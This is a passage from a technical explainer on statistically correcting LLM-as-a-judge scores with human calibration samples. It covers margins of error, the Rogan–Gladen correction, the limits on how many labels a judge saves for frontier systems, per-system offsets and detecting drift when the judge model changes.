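Suppose the judge from the earlier example averages 4.7 both on 2,000 responses that only it scored and on 200 that people rated too. People average 4.1 on the 200, so the correction is −0.6 and the estimate is 4.1. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error is √(0.25/2,000 + 0.64/200), or about 0.058, which gives a 95% margin of error of about ±0.11.

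The 200 human ratings alone would give a standard error of 0.064. The developer would need about 244 human ratings to reach 0.058 without the judge. Adding the 2,000 judge scores therefore reduces the standard error as much as adding about 44 human ratings would.

Scoring more responses with the judge would barely help, because almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 differences between human and judge scores. Even with unlimited judge scores, the estimate would be only about as precise as one from 253 human ratings alone.

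### Why a weakly correlated judge saves so little

The judge reduces the number of human ratings needed only if the differences between its scores and the human ratings vary less than the human ratings do. In the example, the differences have a standard deviation of 0.8 and the human ratings have one of 0.9, so the developer needs almost as many ratings to estimate the average difference as to estimate the average rating. If the judge gave every response a 4.7, the two standard deviations would be equal, and the developer would need as many human ratings as without the judge.

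A very weak judge can even do harm. If the correlation were 0.2 instead of 0.47, the differences would have a standard deviation of 0.94, and the corrected average would be less precise than the human average alone. A weight $\lambda$ solves this problem:

$$\hat\mu_\lambda = \bar h + \lambda\,(\bar j_N - \bar j_n)$$

where $\bar h$ and $\bar j_n$ are the human and judge averages on the calibration sample. With a weight of 0, the estimate is just the human average, and with a weight of 1, it is the corrected average above. When the judge has scored many more responses than people have, the best weight is close to the regression slope. At the best weight, the estimate is never less precise than the human average.

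With unlimited judge scores, this method makes each human rating as informative as $1/(1-\rho^2)$ human ratings used alone, where $\rho$ is the correlation between judge and human scores.

| Correlation with human ratings | 100 human ratings are worth at most |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 526 |

The judges of the Brazilian essays had correlations with human scores between 0.47 and 0.56, so adding their scores to 100 human scores would be as informative as having at most 128 to 146 human scores. Noise in the human ratings also limits how many of them a judge can replace. If a single annotator has a reliability of 0.5, even a perfect judge has a correlation of only 0.71 with that annotator, so adding its scores can make 100 ratings as informative as 200 at most.

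A developer can use the same arithmetic to plan how many human ratings to buy. With the judge in the example and plenty of judge scores, reaching a standard error of 0.05 takes about 253 human ratings instead of 324. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) develops a framework for such calculations. It treats expert ratings as the standard in areas such as safety and mental health, where relying on a judge's opinion instead would be riskier.

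### Correcting yes-or-no verdicts

For verdicts such as "correct" and "incorrect", Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction that Rogan and Gladen introduced in 1978 for medical screening tests. It needs the judge's sensitivity $q_1$, the share of correct answers it passes, and its specificity $q_0$, the share of incorrect answers it fails. If the judge passes a share $p$ of all answers, the estimated share that is really correct is

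$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose a judge passes 90% of correct answers and fails 70% of incorrect ones. If half of a system's answers are correct, the judge rightly passes 45% of all answers and wrongly passes another 15%, for a pass rate of 60%. The formula corrects this to (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1), or 50%. Without the correction, this judge would overrate any system with a true accuracy below 75% and underrate any system above that.

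The correction makes the estimate less precise, because dividing by 0.6 enlarges every error in the numerator. If people check 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers to estimate the two rates, the standard error in this example is about 4.6 percentage points, even with unlimited judge verdicts. If they instead checked 200 random answers from the system and ignored the judge, the standard error would be 3.5 points.

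Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge beats human checking alone. A judge that is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers must be more than about 85% accurate to do so. At 90% accuracy, it does so only when the true share of correct answers is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though stronger models such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on the AlpacaEval benchmark.

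The formula doesn't require the calibration sample to have the same share of correct answers as the new responses. Suppose 75% of the calibration answers are correct. The example judge also passes 75% of them, so its average error is zero, and the unweighted corrected average would not adjust its later verdicts. If only half of the next batch is correct, the unweighted method gives an estimate of 60%, while Lee and colleagues' method gives 50%. Their method does require the judge to be equally accurate on both sets of answers, which may not hold if the new answers are longer or written in a different style.

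They also tested the correction on Chatbot Arena win rates for six models. It removed most of the judge's bias, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to distinguish models with similar win rates.

With few human labels, an estimate of the judge's accuracy can be badly wrong. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, restrict the judge's error rates to a plausible range based on the labels. This adds a little bias but makes the estimate vary less. Their method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or up to about 30% when they also grouped responses by the judge's confidence.

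### Correcting the whole distribution of ratings

Lee and colleagues extend their method to rating scales by estimating how often the judge gives each score to responses that people rated at each level. They simulated 1,000 papers rated by a judge that avoids both ends of a six-level scale, from "strong reject" to "strong accept". Another 200 papers had human ratings for calibration.

| Level | True number | Judge's count | Corrected count |
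|---|---|---|---|
| Strong reject | 50 | 40 | 54 |
| Reject | 150 | 127 | 150 |
| Weak reject | 300 | 322 | 280 |
| Weak accept | 250 | 312 | 265 |
| Accept | 200 | 157 | 195 |
| Strong accept | 50 | 43 | 57 |

The corrected counts look much better overall, but they are averages over ten simulations. The published standard errors imply that in a single simulation, the corrected count for "weak accept" would typically be off by about 40 papers. At both ends of the scale, a single corrected count would be at least as far off as the judge's own count. A developer with only 200 human ratings might do better to merge some levels.

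In this simulation, the true ratings and the judge's ratings both average 3.55, because the judge's errors at the two ends of the scale cancel out. The judge's ratings therefore need no correction if they are used only to estimate the average, but they do need it if they are used to estimate how many papers deserved acceptance.

### The limit for the newest systems

A judge saves the fewest human labels when evaluating the newest and best systems, which is where developers most want help. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed if it is no better at judging than the evaluated system is at its own task.

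Suppose a system gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and a judge gives the right verdict 90% of the time, so it makes 100 mistakes. The judge is most useful if all 100 mistakes are rejections of right answers. It then rejects all 100 wrong answers too, so only half of its rejections are correct. Its verdicts have a squared correlation of 0.44 with the truth, which makes each human label as informative as 1.8 labels without the judge.

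The proof covers pass-or-fail scores and assumes that the developer chooses responses for human checking at random and uses an unbiased estimate. It also assumes that the judge agrees with the human verdict at least half the time, but no more often than the system is right. Dorner and colleagues found a similar limit for the weighted method when the judge reports a probability instead of a verdict. The result doesn't directly cover human ratings from 1 to 5, but the table of correlations does, and there the correlation must be above 0.71 to more than double the value of each human rating.

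High agreement with human ratings doesn't guarantee that a judge will save any human labeling. If a system is right 90% of the time, a judge that passes 90% of its answers at random is correct 82% of the time and gives the right average pass rate. But its verdicts contain no information about which answers are right, so they can't reduce the number of human labels needed.

On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the saving exceeded a factor of two only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When Llama 3.1 405B reported probabilities, the saving also slightly exceeded two for a model about 5% less accurate than itself. On MT-Bench, the saving came close to two for some models but never reached it.

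A judge can save more human labels when judging is easier than doing the task, as it often is with an answer key. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, it can reduce the number of labels needed by at most a factor of four. Developers can save somewhat more by choosing which responses people check instead of sampling evenly, but Dorner and colleagues found that the judge still rarely saved more than half the labels for the strongest systems.

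### Tied scores and unequal offsets

A correction based only on the judge's score leaves tied responses tied, which matters most at the top of the scale. The plus-one judge gave systems C and D only 5s, so its scores would add nothing to the human ratings when comparing the two.

Calibration can also mislead when a developer applies one correction to two systems. The plus-one judge raised system A's average by 0.60 and system B's by 0.80. Subtracting the average offset of 0.70 from both gives 4.05 and 3.70, so the gap is still 0.35 instead of the 0.55 in the human ratings. Subtracting each system's own offset recovers the human averages of 4.15 and 3.60.

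Offsets differ between real systems. Katoch and colleagues estimate that the GPT-4 judge on MT-Bench favored models from its own company by 0.41 on a logarithmic scale, enough for such a model to win 60% of comparisons against an equally good rival. They give no margin of error for the estimate.

A judge can also rank systems in the wrong order. Dorner and colleagues consider judges that use their own answers as the answer key. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 two-choice questions right. System X gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and system Y gets the same 80 plus 15 more. Each extra correct answer differs from the judge's key and counts as wrong, so X scores 95 and Y scores 85, when their true scores are 85 and 95.

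Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when two systems, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, share a calibration sample. Both answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen in percentage points with Mistral Large as the judge, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
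|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| Weighted corrected average, separate calibration | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, the shared correction made a wrong result much worse, yet the result still looked statistically certain. The judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for Gemma and 1.38 for Qwen, where 1 means no ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The weighted average with separate calibration got the direction right but overestimated Gemma's lead, possibly because of an unlucky calibration sample.

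The mathematics result is more worrying because the judge's accuracy did not differ significantly between the two systems. The shared correction still produced a confident lead for Qwen, although the two systems were almost equal. A developer comparing close systems should calibrate each one separately, even if the judge seems equally accurate on both.

### When the judge model changes

A correction can stop working when a provider updates the judge. In Sunkavalli's audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Brazilian essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did. A school that switched models between two years would see scores drop by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, even if its students wrote just as well. Calibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays removed this false decline on average, leaving an error of less than 13 points 95% of the time.

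Sunkavalli also tested a way to detect such changes without new human ratings. The old and new versions score the same 20 essays, and a statistical test checks whether the average difference is zero. The test had at least an 86% chance of detecting the shift for four of the five model changes in the audit. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points between two versions of Claude Opus, took about 100 essays.

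Tracking agreement with human scores was less effective. With 20 essays, it had a 77% chance of detecting the 133-point shift, and the developer can't tell from a drop in agreement how far to move the scores.

A correction may also fail when the rubric changes. When Sunkavalli asked for one overall score instead of five separate ones, some judges became harsher and others more lenient on the same essays, by as much as 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores.

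### A calibration procedure

A developer who wants to compare several systems using a judge could proceed as follows:

1. Choose responses at random from each system and have people rate them without seeing the judge's scores. Have a second person rate at least some of them, to show how noisy the ratings are. If you deliberately include extra low-scoring responses, weight the results to match the full set. For example, if 90% of responses got a 5 from the judge and the average correction is −0.5 for those and −1.0 for the rest, the overall correction is −0.55, even if people rated equal numbers of each.
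2. Check the difference between human and judge scores for each system and at each level of the judge's scores. Grouping by the judge's score avoids mistaking noise in the human ratings for compression. Look closely at the top score, where human ratings may vary widely among responses the judge scored the same.
3. For single scores, start with a mean offset, and use regression if the difference clearly changes with the judge's score. For averages, use the weighted corrected average with a separate calibration sample for each system. Lee and colleagues' formula is more suitable for yes-or-no verdicts if the share of correct answers is likely to change, provided the judge's accuracy stays the same.
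4. Report the raw and corrected averages, the number of human ratings and a margin of error that includes the uncertainty in the correction. If two systems each have a standard error of 0.058 and the samples are separate, the difference has a standard error of 0.082, so a gap below about 0.16 could easily be due to chance. For yes-or-no verdicts, Fiedler recommends also reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each system.
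5. Keep 20 to 100 of the human-rated responses and score them again whenever the judge or its prompt changes. If the scores have moved, recalculate the correction. Collect new human ratings when the evaluated system or the rubric changes, because the old responses can't reveal how the judge treats the new ones.
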